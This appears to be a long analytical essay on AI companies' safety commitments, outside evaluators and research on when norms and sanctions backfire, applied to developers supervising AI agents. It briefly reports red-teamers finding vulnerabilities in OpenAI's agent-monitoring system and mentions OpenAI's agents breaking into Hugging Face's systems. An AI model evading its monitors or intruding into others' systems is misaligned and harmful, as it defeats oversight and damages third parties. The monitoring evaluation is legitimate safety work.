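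Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds that work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR's first report based on the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

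Even so, the report used inside evidence that bears on one of the company's own thresholds, which no scorecard had done. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with the policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Institute's reviewers had urged Anthropic to replace such wording with numbers. A number would help, but it might not have settled this case. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so people could still have disputed whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly twice that rate.

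Outsiders can also find faults that staff have missed. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, finished three weeks of attacks on the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They reported several new vulnerabilities (METR lists the exercise among its updates). But thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four new evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

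### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The accord is one page long, and the president described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

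Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is supposed to test both, and an independent board committee oversees the process. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, so two companies could meet it with audits of very different depth.

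Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. OpenAI has presented its four evaluators as part of its work under the accord, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access. The deadlines are only now approaching, so it is too early to say who has complied. The dates make compliance easier to judge than it was in 2023, when the White House obtained commitments without any mechanism for monitoring them, but a company could meet every deadline without changing how its engineers work.

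### Would they have done the same without promising?

Companies that promise more tend to score better, which is weak evidence that promises work. Wang and colleagues gave companies that signed in July 2023 an average score of 69%, and those that signed in September 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

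Suppose ten careful companies each follow 70% of good safety practices, and ten careless ones each follow 40%. Eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones sign a pledge, but signing doesn't change what any of them do. The signatories will still average 64% and the others 46%, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from which companies chose to sign.

Six of the seven early signatories are large developers that also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, no better than many later signatories. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that size and resources may matter more than the date of signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, compared with what they would have done anyway.

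A better test would follow staff over time, as He and colleagues did with one company's records of its developers' output. With similar records from AI companies, researchers could count how often engineers reported a worrying test result, and how often a report delayed a launch, before and after a company made a commitment. They would need to compare that company with one that had made no such commitment, and to account for incidents that could also change engineers' behaviour. For example, Altman's pledge came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which alone may have made engineers more careful.

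As a simpler first step, evaluators who already work inside these companies could pick one published commitment, ask the engineers it covers what it requires of them, and count how many answer correctly.

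## When does strengthening a norm make behaviour worse?

Strengthening a norm can increase the conduct it was meant to reduce. Researchers have described how this can happen with published averages, warnings, fines, strict rules, social pressure and disapproval. The best-known demonstrations come from outside AI, and some have had mixed results in later tests. None of them involved developers supervising AI agents, so the AI examples below are inferences unless otherwise noted.

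### People who already do better than average

A published average gives people something to compare themselves with. Those who do worse than average may try harder, but those who do better may relax when they learn that they have been making an unusual effort.

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues tested this on household electricity use in San Marcos, California (*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, 2007). They read the meters of 290 homes and hung two notices on each door, a week apart. Every notice gave the household's recent daily use, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average and a frowning one if it had used more. The table shows how daily use changed in the week after the first notice.

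| Household's use before the notices | Notice with the average only | Notice with the average and a face |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 kWh | −1.72 kWh |
| Below average | +0.89 kWh | +0.24 kWh |

Households below the average increased their energy use by about 9% when the notice gave only the average. When the notice also had a smiling face, the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Because more households were below the average than above it, the increase among those below nearly cancelled out the decrease among those above in the average-only group. A utility that looked only at total consumption would have seen a drop of about 0.05 kWh per household and concluded that the notice did nothing.

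Some of this drift would have happened without any notice. A family that used very little electricity in one fortnight, perhaps because it was away, will probably use more in the next. Every household received a notice, so the experiment cannot show how large this rebound was. The homes with smiling faces are a partial check, because they were just as likely to rebound and barely did. However, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two groups of low users was 0.65 kWh, with a margin of error of about 0.9 either way. In the three weeks after the second notice, the gap grew to about 0.9 kWh, which was just large enough to be statistically significant.

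Looking back on their experiment, Schultz and colleagues (2018) describe how a company called Opower later sent millions of homes similar reports, which combined a comparison with a sign of approval. At first, Opower compared these homes with randomly chosen homes that got no report. Average savings ranged from 2% to 5%. Savings of this size are compatible with the tiny effects in the reviews of norm messages, because households differ so much that a 2% saving is equivalent to a *d* of only about 0.04. Opower's results are evidence that the combined message can help a little, but not that the average alone does harm.

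The risk arises when people learn that they are doing better than others and that they didn't have to. Suppose a company tells each developer how many planted dangerous commands she caught and how many her colleagues caught on average. If her colleagues resembled Anthropic's paid testers, the average would be very low, and a developer who had caught half might decide that she could read less. The company could thank her and ask her to keep going, much as careful households were given a smiling face. Since it already knows her score, it could also leave the average out of her message.

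### Condemning a practice as widespread

People who read a notice condemning a common practice also learn that the practice is common. The usual example is Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where official signs warned that visitors were stealing 14 tons of fossilised wood a year, mostly one small piece at a time.

Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested whether such warnings encouraged theft. Over five weekends they placed pieces of wood along three paths, rotated four signs among the entrances, and counted how many pieces disappeared. About 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

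| Message on the sign | Pieces taken |
|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 7.92% |

Theft was highest with the sign about past thefts, where visitors took 19 of 240 pieces, and lowest with the plain request not to steal, where they took 5 of 300. These counts are small, and the analysis treated each piece as a separate decision, so one family taking several pieces could have noticeably changed the result. The difference between telling visitors that many others had stolen and telling them that most had not was too small to be statistically significant.

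These figures compare the signs only with one another, so they cannot show that the worst sign led to more theft than no sign. A Macmillan textbook reports that it did. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* describes another experiment at the park, with a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. Compared with that rate, 7.92% would look like a real increase if both experiments had counted thefts in the same way.

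An experiment on hikers in California's Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks had the opposite result. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9% of hikers left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7% when a sign said that many past visitors had left it, and 5% when a sign asked them not to. The supposedly harmful message reduced straying, though by much less than a direct request did. The evidence therefore better supports the conclusion that complaining about how common a practice is loses most of the benefit of asking people to stop. Whether it makes behaviour worse than saying nothing probably depends on what people believed beforehand.

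A company that wants developers to read what they approve could therefore ask them to ("Please don't approve a deletion until you have checked which files it covers") instead of complaining that most don't. The request would probably work best inside the permission box. The company should not hide the share of unread approvals from auditors or the managers responsible for safety, but it can leave that figure out of a message meant to change habits.

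### A fine that becomes a price

People sometimes do the right thing because they would feel bad about imposing on someone else. If an organisation then introduces a small fine, people may start to see the fine as the price of imposing.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents arrived late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about $380. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. Averaging across centres gives the following weekly numbers of late pick-ups.

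| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high even after the centres removed the fine. One explanation is that parents had come to see lateness as a service they were buying. Another, which Gneezy and Rustichini develop at length, is that parents learned from the fine how the centres would respond to lateness. The contract did not specify the consequences of lateness, and some parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. Once the notice went up, they had reason to think $3 was the worst that could happen. This would explain why lateness rose gradually, as parents tested how the centres would react, and why it did not fall when the fine ended.

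Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to distinguish the price explanation from its rivals. Participants accepted payment to do a task, and if they broke the agreement they kept the money but left their partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether there was no fine, a small fine or one proportional to the extra work. But fines payable to the partner made people who cared about others less likely to comply, and self-interested people more likely to. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others complied more. This supports the price explanation, because it is harder to see a fine as payment for the harm when the person harmed doesn't receive it.

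Other attempts to reproduce the day-care result have failed. Online participants who read about a similar situation said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and the effect disappeared once the fine ended. People may not know how they would really react, but lateness also fell among real parents in a French town. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at the 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town began fining late parents in January 2013.

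The French scheme differed from the Israeli one in several ways. Parents helped design it through a working group. The town justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff, although the direct cost was only about €9,000 a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children whose parents were persistently late. Deschamps and Pénin think these features preserved the sense of duty. They had no comparison group, so something else may have reduced lateness that year, and they cannot tell which feature mattered most. Lateness was also rare in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with about 5% in Haifa by a rough count.

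Some evidence supports the broader idea that incentives can weaken good motives. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, a page in a database of replications, records a 2017 finding of this kind that other researchers replicated in 2024.

A company could recreate the Haifa conditions by charging a team's budget $50 each time the team lets an agent change live systems without review. A team with a deadline might find that cheap and stop feeling that it owed anyone an apology, especially if the money went to the colleagues who clean up afterwards. Based on the French scheme, a company could instead let developers help set the penalty, explain who gets hurt, and make the penalty larger for more dangerous actions, with the loss of agent privileges as a last resort. Making penalties as harsh as possible is not a safe alternative, since in some models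 of races between AI developers, punishment can be excessive.

### A rule far stricter than prevailing opinion

A rule needs people to enforce it, and they may refuse if they think it is too harsh. The legal scholar Dan Kahan called this the problem of "sticky norms". Police officers, prosecutors and jurors share many of their society's attitudes. If a new law condemns something much more severely than they do, they look for reasons not to apply it, and everyone else concludes from their leniency that the conduct is acceptable. Kahan therefore recommended "gentle nudges" over "hard shoves". Officials will enforce a law that is only slightly stricter than current opinion, and legislators can tighten it again once opinion has moved.

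Some of the evidence comes from rape law. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group Kahan worked with, describes an experiment in which people judged a case under different legal definitions of rape, including one that required affirmative consent. They were about as likely to convict under any of these definitions as people given none. Judges seem to behave similarly. When legislators reform one part of the traditional definition, courts usually reinterpret the remaining parts in ways that limit the change.

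Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, built a mathematical model of a related problem, in which citizens themselves do much of the enforcing by reporting one another. Each person in the model has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion or taking risks at work. She chooses how far to go and then meets a partner at random. Leaving out the harm that others do to her and any fine, her loss is

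*a*(*B* − *θ*)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*′)²

where *θ* is the level she prefers, *B* is her actual level, *B*′ is her partner's, and *a* is the weight she gives to her own preference. The first term is the cost of departing from what she wants, and the second is the cost of being out of step with her partner. Without a law, everyone compromises between their own preference and the average one. If *a* is 0.5 and preferences spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone who prefers 0.9 settles on 0.7.

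Now the government sets a maximum level. It catches some offenders itself, and partners can report others. An offender who is caught pays a fine and has to come down to the legal maximum. A law-abiding partner always gains from reporting, because it reduces both the harm she suffers and the mismatch between them. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation would probably expose her too. The chance of getting caught is therefore

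*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

where *p* is the chance that the government notices by itself and *s* is the share of people who obey.

Suppose that *p* is 5% and the penalty is 10 points. If 80% of people obey a mild law, an offender has an 81% chance of getting caught and an expected penalty of 8.1. If only 30% obey a strict law, the chance falls to about 34% and the expected penalty to 3.4. Someone who would gain 5 points from an offence would obey the mild law and break the strict one. Once she breaks it, she can no longer report others, which makes breaking it safer for the next person. These numbers are invented, but this feedback is the core of the model. Unless the fine is high enough, the same law can lead to full compliance or widespread lawbreaking, depending on what people expect of one another.

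Strict laws can also make the worst offenders worse. An offender avoids punishment only if her partner is also an offender, so she adjusts her behaviour to other offenders rather than to the whole population. If everyone who prefers a level above 0.6 breaks the law, the average preference among them is 0.8, and the person who settled on 0.7 without a law now chooses 0.85. But a stricter law also makes the people who still obey it behave better. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and whether most of the damage comes from a few extreme cases.

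Acemoglu and Jackson did not test this theory with an experiment. Its emphasis on reporting is realistic, since they cite figures from 2014 showing that tips first exposed 42% of workplace fraud cases and law enforcement only 2%. The model's assumption that reporting has no downside for the reporter is less realistic, but removing it would generally make enforcement weaker.

A more serious objection is that laws sometimes change the norms they conflict with. Acemoglu and Jackson themselves describe how civil rights legislation transformed the American South, where open racism had been common until the late 1950s. Lane et al. (2023) tested for this effect by asking people to judge nearly identical acts on either side of a legal limit, such as driving with a blood alcohol level just below or just above 0.08%. They found that the law can change how acceptable people think an act is. A strict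 rule may therefore win people over, but it has to do so before widespread violation makes it look ineffective.

For a software company, the clearest example of sharply tightening a norm would be a total ban on automatic approval. If most developers use automatic approval, many of them in isolated environments where it does little harm, the ban would immediately make most of the staff rule-breakers. One of them who then saw a colleague give an unsupervised agent access to a live customer database might not report it, because someone could check her own settings too. Acemoglu and Jackson find this kind of spillover when they extend their model to several laws. In the extended model, an excessively strict law against one kind of conduct can stop people from reporting much more serious offences.

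The model is a reason to tighten rules in stages. A company could start by banning automatic approval only where an agent can reach sensitive data. Developers would probably support this, since most of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey already refused agents such access. Once most people follow the rule and expect others to, the company could extend it to more systems. It could also promise not to punish people for their own minor breaches when they report a serious risk. But agents may cause damage before the stricter rules are in place, so a company that has just had a serious incident may reasonably prefer a strict rule from the start and spend heavily on checking compliance itself.

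### Pressure that provokes resistance

People who feel that someone is trying to take away a choice may want it more. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. A person who reacts this way does more of the forbidden thing than if nobody had mentioned it, rather than just ignoring the rule. Similarly, people sometimes break a norm they associate with a group they dislike to show that they don't belong to it.

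Opower's energy reports provide some evidence of the second response. Schultz and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the company's data by Costa and Kahn (2013), who found that the reports reduced electricity use overall but increased it among politically conservative households that used more than average, did not donate to environmental organisations and did not pay extra for renewable energy. These households had learned that their neighbours used less, so drift towards the average cannot explain the increase. Schultz and colleagues suggest that they saw saving energy as something other people did and wanted to set themselves apart from those people.

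The finding is suggestive but not strong. Dividing a sample by political views, past consumption, donations and energy contracts creates many possible subgroups, and one of them may show a reversal by chance. The finding also came from a mailed sheet of paper that nobody had to read or obey. In the research on moral appeals, pushy language made messages less effective, which is not the same as making them backfire. Messages about what others approve of were more likely to backfire than other messages, which fits reactance better, although people may have had other reasons to reject them. That result also conflicts with the results at Petrified Forest, where "please don't" was the most successful sign, possibly because it was a polite request about something few visitors felt entitled to do.

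Developers may be more likely to resist a norm if they see control over their tools as part of their job, or if they associate AI safety with a camp they do not belong to. If a distant safety team tells them that "responsible engineers" never use automatic approval, it could irritate the developers whose habits most need to change. A respected member of the developers' own team might do better by describing an accident that an agent nearly caused, then letting colleagues choose to protect the company's data either by reading each command or by working in an isolated environment.

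### Disapproval that drives a practice out of sight

Disapproval gives people a reason not to be seen doing something. They can either stop or hide it, and hiding is often easier. This problem differs from that of a rule people think is too strict, because everyone may agree with the norm in public.

Some of the research on this question concerns AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports a series of experiments on how people regard colleagues who use AI at work. Participants who imagined using an AI tool expected others to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used a conventional one, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar penalty among engineers.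 The researchers showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence about 9% lower than the others did.

Both sets of experiments support the first half of the mechanism, that people are penalised for admitting to AI use and know it. They provide weaker evidence for the second half. An employee who says in a questionnaire that she would rather not mention her AI use may still mention it when her manager asks. The penalty in these experiments was also for using AI at all, not specifically for using it carelessly. It may shrink as AI use becomes universal, since engineers have little reason to look down on colleagues for doing what they do themselves.

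Employers who ban AI tools often worry that staff will switch to personal accounts. This is plausible, because an employee needs only a browser and her own subscription. It is difficult to prove, though, because a survey taken after a ban would also count people who already used personal accounts before it. The company's own records could be misleading, since they would show AI use falling whether employees had stopped or switched to personal accounts. A convincing study would measure personal account use before and after a ban, in both the departments it covers and similar ones it does not.

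If a ban has this effect, it can increase the danger even when total use goes down. On a company account, an employer can limit what an agent may do, log its actions and block certain commands. A developer who runs the same agent on a personal account may lose all these protections, and if the agent leaks a file, she has a strong reason not to tell anyone. The effect is most likely with a practice, such as automatic approval, that saves people a lot of time, leaves few traces and is easily available elsewhere.

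An employer can reduce the temptation by providing an approved way to do the same work, such as an isolated environment where agents run without interruption. It can also direct its disapproval at specific practices rather than at AI use in general. "Don't let an agent touch customer data unsupervised" gives developers no reason to hide the rest of their AI use, whereas "real engineers don't need AI" does. It can also treat mistakes that people disclose early more leniently than mistakes that someone else discovers. Repeated breaches should still have consequences, because people may otherwise come to think that owning up is all the rule requires.

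### Is backfire common?

There is a good case that norm messages do not commonly backfire. Surprising results attract attention, such as a fine that makes people later or a warning that encourages thieves. Publication bias exaggerates the benefits of norm messages, and it could exaggerate their harms too. Several of the classic results have also looked weaker in later tests. Fines worked in the French town, the regretful sign in the Sequoia forests was better than no sign, and Opower's reports saved energy on average. Xu's team also found no type of moral appeal that did harm on average.

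An average can hide a group whose behaviour got worse. This almost happened in San Marcos, where households that had used little electricity began to use more, while heavy users cut back. Kornhauser and colleagues found the same average performance with and without a fine because two groups had reacted in opposite directions. Moral reminders had a positive effect on average, but 12% of them backfired. Other backfires may never be published, because a company has little reason to report that its own campaign made things worse.

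For an employer, how many people react badly to a notice matters less than which people do. A notice that makes 50 careless developers slightly more careful may do more harm than good if it also makes the one person who oversees the payment system less careful. Before sending a notice to everyone, a company could try it on a random half of its teams and compare them with the other half, separately for developers who had been careful and those who had been careless.

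The table lists predictions for AI work based on the evidence. Researchers have tested these mechanisms only in other settings, except for the penalty for admitting AI use.

| Condition | Example in AI work | Predicted direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn that they do better than average | A careful developer hears how few dangerous commands her colleagues catch | Careful people get worse, careless ones improve, and the total may not change | Moderate to weak: one field experiment, with no group that received no notice |
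| A message presents a bad practice as common | An email complains that most developers approve actions unread | Less improvement than a direct request, and possibly worse than no message | Moderate for the first prediction, weak and contradictory for the second |
| A small, fixed fine replaces a sense of duty | A team pays $50 for each unreviewed change | Conscientious people get worse and self-interested ones improve | Mixed: a striking field experiment, partial support in the laboratory, and contrary results elsewhere |
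| A rule is much stricter than most people's views | A company bans all automatic approval overnight | More people break the rule, fewer report others, and the worst offenders take more risks | Mostly theoretical, with some evidence that laws can also change norms |
| Pressure seems to come from outsiders or to remove a valued choice | A remote safety team lectures developers about their tools | Some people do more of what the message condemns | Weak: mainly a subgroup in one reanalysis |
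| A disapproved practice is useful and easy to hide | Developers move agents to personal accounts after a ban | Less visible use, with an uncertain effect on total use and more risk per use | Good that people expect and suffer a penalty for admitting AI use, weak that bans cause concealment |

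## What do sanctions add to a published commitment?

In laboratory experiments, the prospect of a sanction can get most people to do their share when they would otherwise leave the work to others. This works best when everyone can see who broke the rule and the penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. The effect of a milder penalty depends on who introduced it and what people infer from it about one another. There are no such experiments on AI companies' commitments. The closest substitutes are a mathematical model of an AI race and the history of a safety programme in the chemical industry.

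### Cooperation with and without punishment

Economists study sanctions with public goods games, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person gains more by keeping their own money while the others contribute. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play such a game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put some into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but cost the contributor a net 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed fully ended with 44.

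The students played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra stage. In that stage, they saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to reduce that person's earnings. Taking away 10% of someone's earnings for the round cost one token, and taking away 100% cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new one each round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
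|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as students could punish each other and dropped as soon as that option was removed, so the threat itself seems to have mattered. Students punished those who contributed less than the others, and more heavily the further they fell short. They did this even in groups that changed every round, where they had almost no chance of meeting the same person again and benefiting from that person's higher contributions.

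Punishment alone did not create a common standard in groups whose members kept changing. In the last round, their contributions were spread across the whole range, while 82.5% of students in fixed groups contributed everything. People who keep meeting can work out what they expect of one another. A published commitment might give strangers a similar reference point, though the experiment did not include one.

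The students also had something that an employer or regulator often lacks, which is an exact and immediate record of what everybody did.

### Penalties too small to deter

Many workplace standards carry only a mild penalty, such as an awkward conversation with a manager. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) tested whether a penalty can work when people still gain by breaking the rule. They put 102 students in groups of three and gave each student 20 points. The rule required students to contribute all their points to a shared account, but a student gained 10 points by keeping everything instead. The severe penalty for contributing less than the full amount was 14 points, which exceeded that gain, and the mild penalty was only 4.

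The researchers imposed the rule and its penalty on some students. The others decided on them by majority vote in their groups. The table shows the average contribution as a share of the maximum.

| | Imposed by the researchers | Accepted in a vote | Rejected in a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild penalty | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe penalty | 93% | 96% | 15% |

Imposing the mild penalty made no statistically significant difference compared with the 30% contributed by students who had no rule and no vote. The same penalty worked much better when a group had voted for it. Students who had voted against the mild penalty contributed 68% if it passed anyway and 23% if it failed, much like those who had voted for it, so the result is not explained by cooperative people being more likely to vote yes.

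The vote changed students' expectations of one another. Students expected the other two members to contribute about a quarter of the maximum if neither supported the rule, and about 95% if both did. In Bicchieri's terms, a yes vote raised students' empirical expectations, and many of them were willing to obey if others did. Everyone played once and anonymously, so fear of colleagues' disapproval cannot explain this.

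The experiment probably shows the effect of a vote at its strongest, because students stated in advance what they would contribute for each possible number of yes votes, which drew their attention to the votes. The result still supports letting developers help set a standard, as parents did in the French town where fines for late pick-ups seemed to work. It also suggests that managers take a risk when they hold a vote they might lose, because if the rule is publicly rejected, everyone learns how little support it has.

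A mild penalty can also replace some of the pressure that people would otherwise put on one another. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (Kube and Traxler, 2010) found that legal sanctions partly crowded out social ones in the laboratory, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less overall.

### A penalty that signals a problem

Introducing a penalty can suggest that people have been misbehaving. Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011), in *Sanctions that Signal*, studied this in an experiment with 243 participants. In each group of three, two members chose an effort level between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts minus 85% of their own, so working hard paid only if the other person did too. The third member, a kind of manager, earned more as the lower of the two efforts rose.

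The groups played twice, and before the second round some learned that they would lose half a point for every point their effort fell below 170. This reduced the net cost of an extra point of effort from 0.85 to 0.35. When the experimenters imposed the penalty on every group in a session, effort rose significantly more than in groups with no penalty.

In other groups, the manager saw both workers' first-round efforts and decided whether to introduce the penalty. The workers did not know each other's efforts. Those who had made little effort responded much as similar workers did when the experimenters imposed the penalty. Those who had worked fairly hard responded less, apparently because they took the manager's decision as a sign that their partner had not worked hard. The working paper reported that this cancelled the benefit of the penalty for them. The abstract of the published version,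 *Sanctions that signal* (2013), reports only a significant reduction in the benefit.

Their inference may have been wrong. Managers imposed the penalty in 29 of 49 groups, but these groups had not done detectably worse in the first round. The lower effort in each group averaged 135 in groups that got the penalty and 138 in those that did not.

A company that inspects its logs and then announces a penalty for approving without reading could discourage its careful developers in the same way, because they may conclude that their colleagues have been careless and their own effort is wasted. The company could avoid some of this by including the penalty in the standard from the start, or by introducing it everywhere on a date fixed in advance. Neither would help much after a publicised accident, when everyone already knows that something went wrong.

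### When should an AI race be safe?

In all of these experiments, the correct choice was to contribute or work harder. With a new technology, people may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a situation in which the correct choice depends on how large the risk is.

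In the model, two companies race to develop a valuable AI system. Safe development costs more and has speed 1. Unsafe development is *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* the company suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Companies that finish together share the prize. The model averages payoffs over the length of the race, so the same prize is worth more if it comes sooner.

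Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe company that wins alone. The costs and profits along the way are small by comparison, so this example ignores them. Two safe companies then get 50 each. Two unsafe ones get 75 each if they avoid disaster, or 75 × (1 − *p*) on average. An unsafe company racing a safe one finishes first and gets 150 × (1 − *p*) on average, while its rival gets nothing.

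| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Each company if both are safe | Each company if both are unsafe | An unsafe company with a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 20% risk, the companies do better if both are unsafe, because they get the prize much sooner. At 60%, they do better if both are safe. But each company can still raise its payoff by being unsafe, from 50 to 60 if its rival is safe and from 0 to 30 if its rival is unsafe. Both therefore have a reason to be unsafe, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50.

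This conflict exists when the risk, *p*, is between about 0.33 and 0.78. At the lower limit, 1 − 1/*s*, two unsafe companies do exactly as well as two safe ones. The upper limit, 1 − 1/(3*s*), assumes that a company's rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe development then earns 25 on average, and unsafe development earns 112.5 × (1 − *p*), which is more whenever *p* is below 0.78. Above that level, companies choose safety without any help.

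Companies in the model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally try another at random. Han and colleagues calculated how much time a population of 100 companies would spend using each strategy.

### Punishing only broken pledges

The simplest remedy is to punish every company that takes risks. In the model, punishment slows a company down. If it cuts an unsafe company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, a safe rival will overtake it, even if the rival slows itself by 0.3 to punish it. That helps when the risk is 60%, but when the risk is 20% it leads to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation, pushing companies into safe development that earns them 50 each instead of 60.

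A regulator could avoid it by punishing risk-taking only when *p* is above 0.33, but would have to know *p* to do so. Early in a technology's development, nobody may have the data to estimate *p*, and by the time someone does, the technology may be hard to control.

Han and colleagues propose letting each company decide whether to pledge safe development. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and only a company that pledges and then takes risks can be punished. They compare five strategies:

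- Enforcers pledge and develop safely if their rival pledges too. They pay to punish a rival that breaks its pledge, and take risks themselves if the rival refuses to make one.
- Lenient pledgers behave like enforcers but never pay to punish anyone.
- Cheats pledge and take risks anyway.
- Open risk-takers refuse to pledge and take risks.
- Independent safe companies refuse to pledge but always develop safely.

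The payoffs above show why this can work. At a 20% risk, open risk-takers get 60 whether they meet one another or an enforcer, because the enforcer responds by taking risks too. Enforcers get only 50 when they meet each other, so open risk-taking spreads. At a 60% risk, two enforcers still get 50 each, but an open risk-taker gets 30 against an enforcer or another open risk-taker, so enforcers spread. If pledging barely reduces a company's payoff, the switch happens at a risk of about 33%, the same point at which the companies' shared interest changes, so no regulator has to know where that point is.

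Sanctions keep cheats from ruining the scheme. At a 60% risk, a cheat facing an enforcer would get 60 if nobody slowed it down, more than the 50 it could earn honestly. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive when punishing slows the enforcer as much as it slows the cheat. When the risk is high enough, independent safe companies take over and the pledge is no longer needed.

The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Punishing all risk-taking again suppressed risks that were worth taking, while punishing only broken pledges did not. Halving the penalty reduced over-regulation but also made the scheme less effective where companies needed a push towards safety.

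### Three assumptions that matter

The most consequential assumption is that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. Real ones can harm others, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Suppose that each company's disaster also costs outsiders *h*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Two unsafe companies are then better for everyone than two safe ones only if

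75 × (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h* > 50

which means that *p* must be below 25/(75 + *h*). If *h* is zero, the limit is 33%, as before. If outsiders lose 50, as much as a safe company earns, the limit falls to 20%. If they lose 425, it falls to 5%.

The companies' own payoffs stay the same, so open risk-takers still do well at any risk below 33%. In the last example, risks between 5% and 33% are now bad for society, but the pledge cannot stop these companies from taking them because they never made it. A penalty for all risk-taking would be too strict in the original model but would help here. Outsiders can also benefit from getting a useful technology sooner, which would push the 5% limit back up. But for the gravest dangers in AI companies' own safety frameworks, the possible losses to others are probably much larger than the benefit of a faster launch.

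The model also assumes that companies can see when a rival breaks its pledge. If some cheating goes unnoticed, the sanction has to be strong enough to compensate. As a rough illustration, suppose a company that cheats earns nothing if its rival detects it and the full amount otherwise. At a 60% risk of disaster, keeping the pledge is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 17%. At a 40% risk, undetected cheating earns 90, so the chance has to be above 44%. Detection therefore matters most when the danger is moderate and cheating is most tempting.

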